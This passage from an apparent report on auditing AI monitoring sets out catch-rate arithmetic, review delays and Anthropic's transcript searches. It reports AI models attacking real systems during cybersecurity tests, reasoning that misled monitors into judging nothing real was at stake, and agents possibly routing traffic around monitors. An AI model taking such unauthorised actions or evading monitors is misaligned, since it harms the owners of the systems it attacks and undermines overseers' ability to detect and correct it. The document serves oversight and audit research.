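| Coverage | Share of model outputs that the company monitors, for each type of deployment | Activity that no monitor reads |
| Monitor and filters | Share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer | Correct flags that the filters discard |
| Human review | Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Wrongful reversals |
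| Response | Time between an attack and its detection | Damage that an agent can do before anyone knows |
| Test quality | Evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble likely real ones | Whether the second and third figures mean anything |

Multiplying the first three measures gives the share of attacks that a company catches. If it monitors 95% of activity, 75% of the attacks in that activity reach a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the company catches 57% of attacks, although none of the three figures looks alarming alone. This assumes that attacks are no more common in unmonitored activity.

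The second measure matters most at Anthropic's scale. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's figures that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them. Automated filters therefore make nearly all the dismissals, so testing only the human reviewers would miss most of the possible wrongful ones.

GovAI's list has no measure of false alarms, so a company should also report how often its reviewers escalate harmless transcripts.

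Audits also need to measure the whole delay, not just the time to detection. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time before the flag, the time before a person reviews it, and the time before somebody fixes the problem. In one OpenAI incident, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, so the detection time alone would have left out most of the delay. At 50 reviews a week, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years, although staff could presumably speed up in an emergency.

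*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that independent evaluators work with a company to examine how much activity its monitors cover, how accurate those monitors are, and whether flags reach the right people. The evaluators could also test whether an agent can route its own traffic around the monitor, which would reveal some gaps that an audit of existing logs would miss.

### Anthropic's transcript searches

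An audit may also have to reopen old cases that nobody flagged at the time. Anthropic did this in July 2026 and found that its models had attacked real systems three times. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced the results on 30 July. The Office of Rep. Casar noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

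The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. To work quickly, Anthropic relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. When it scanned the missing set, it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

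The first scan could not have found an incident outside the 141,000 transcripts it judged, however well it judged them. Similarly, an auditor who samples only from the cases a system has listed can't find a case missing from that list, even with a larger sample. The scan's list was wrong, and Anthropic found out only because it had to prepare the material for somebody else.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, subagents' logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and marked 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

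Finding the four incidents again is like a small test with seeded cases. The result is encouraging, but a search that caught only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about 3% of the time. The test was also easier than an ordinary one, because the people who designed the search already knew about the incidents, and all four came from tests built by the same partner.

A random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would add little. If an auditor read 3,000 of them and found no missed cases, the result would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, which would be about 472,000 missed cases in total. Planting a few hundred varied examples and counting how many survive both stages would test the search better for events this rare.

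Anthropic also changed its mind about incidents it had already found. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. It later reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

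The same reasoning could have misled an automated auditor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A company that rechecks old verdicts should therefore have some auditors judge the actions and their results before reading the agent's explanation. Logs kept for only six months would have been deleted before Anthropic found the January incident in August.
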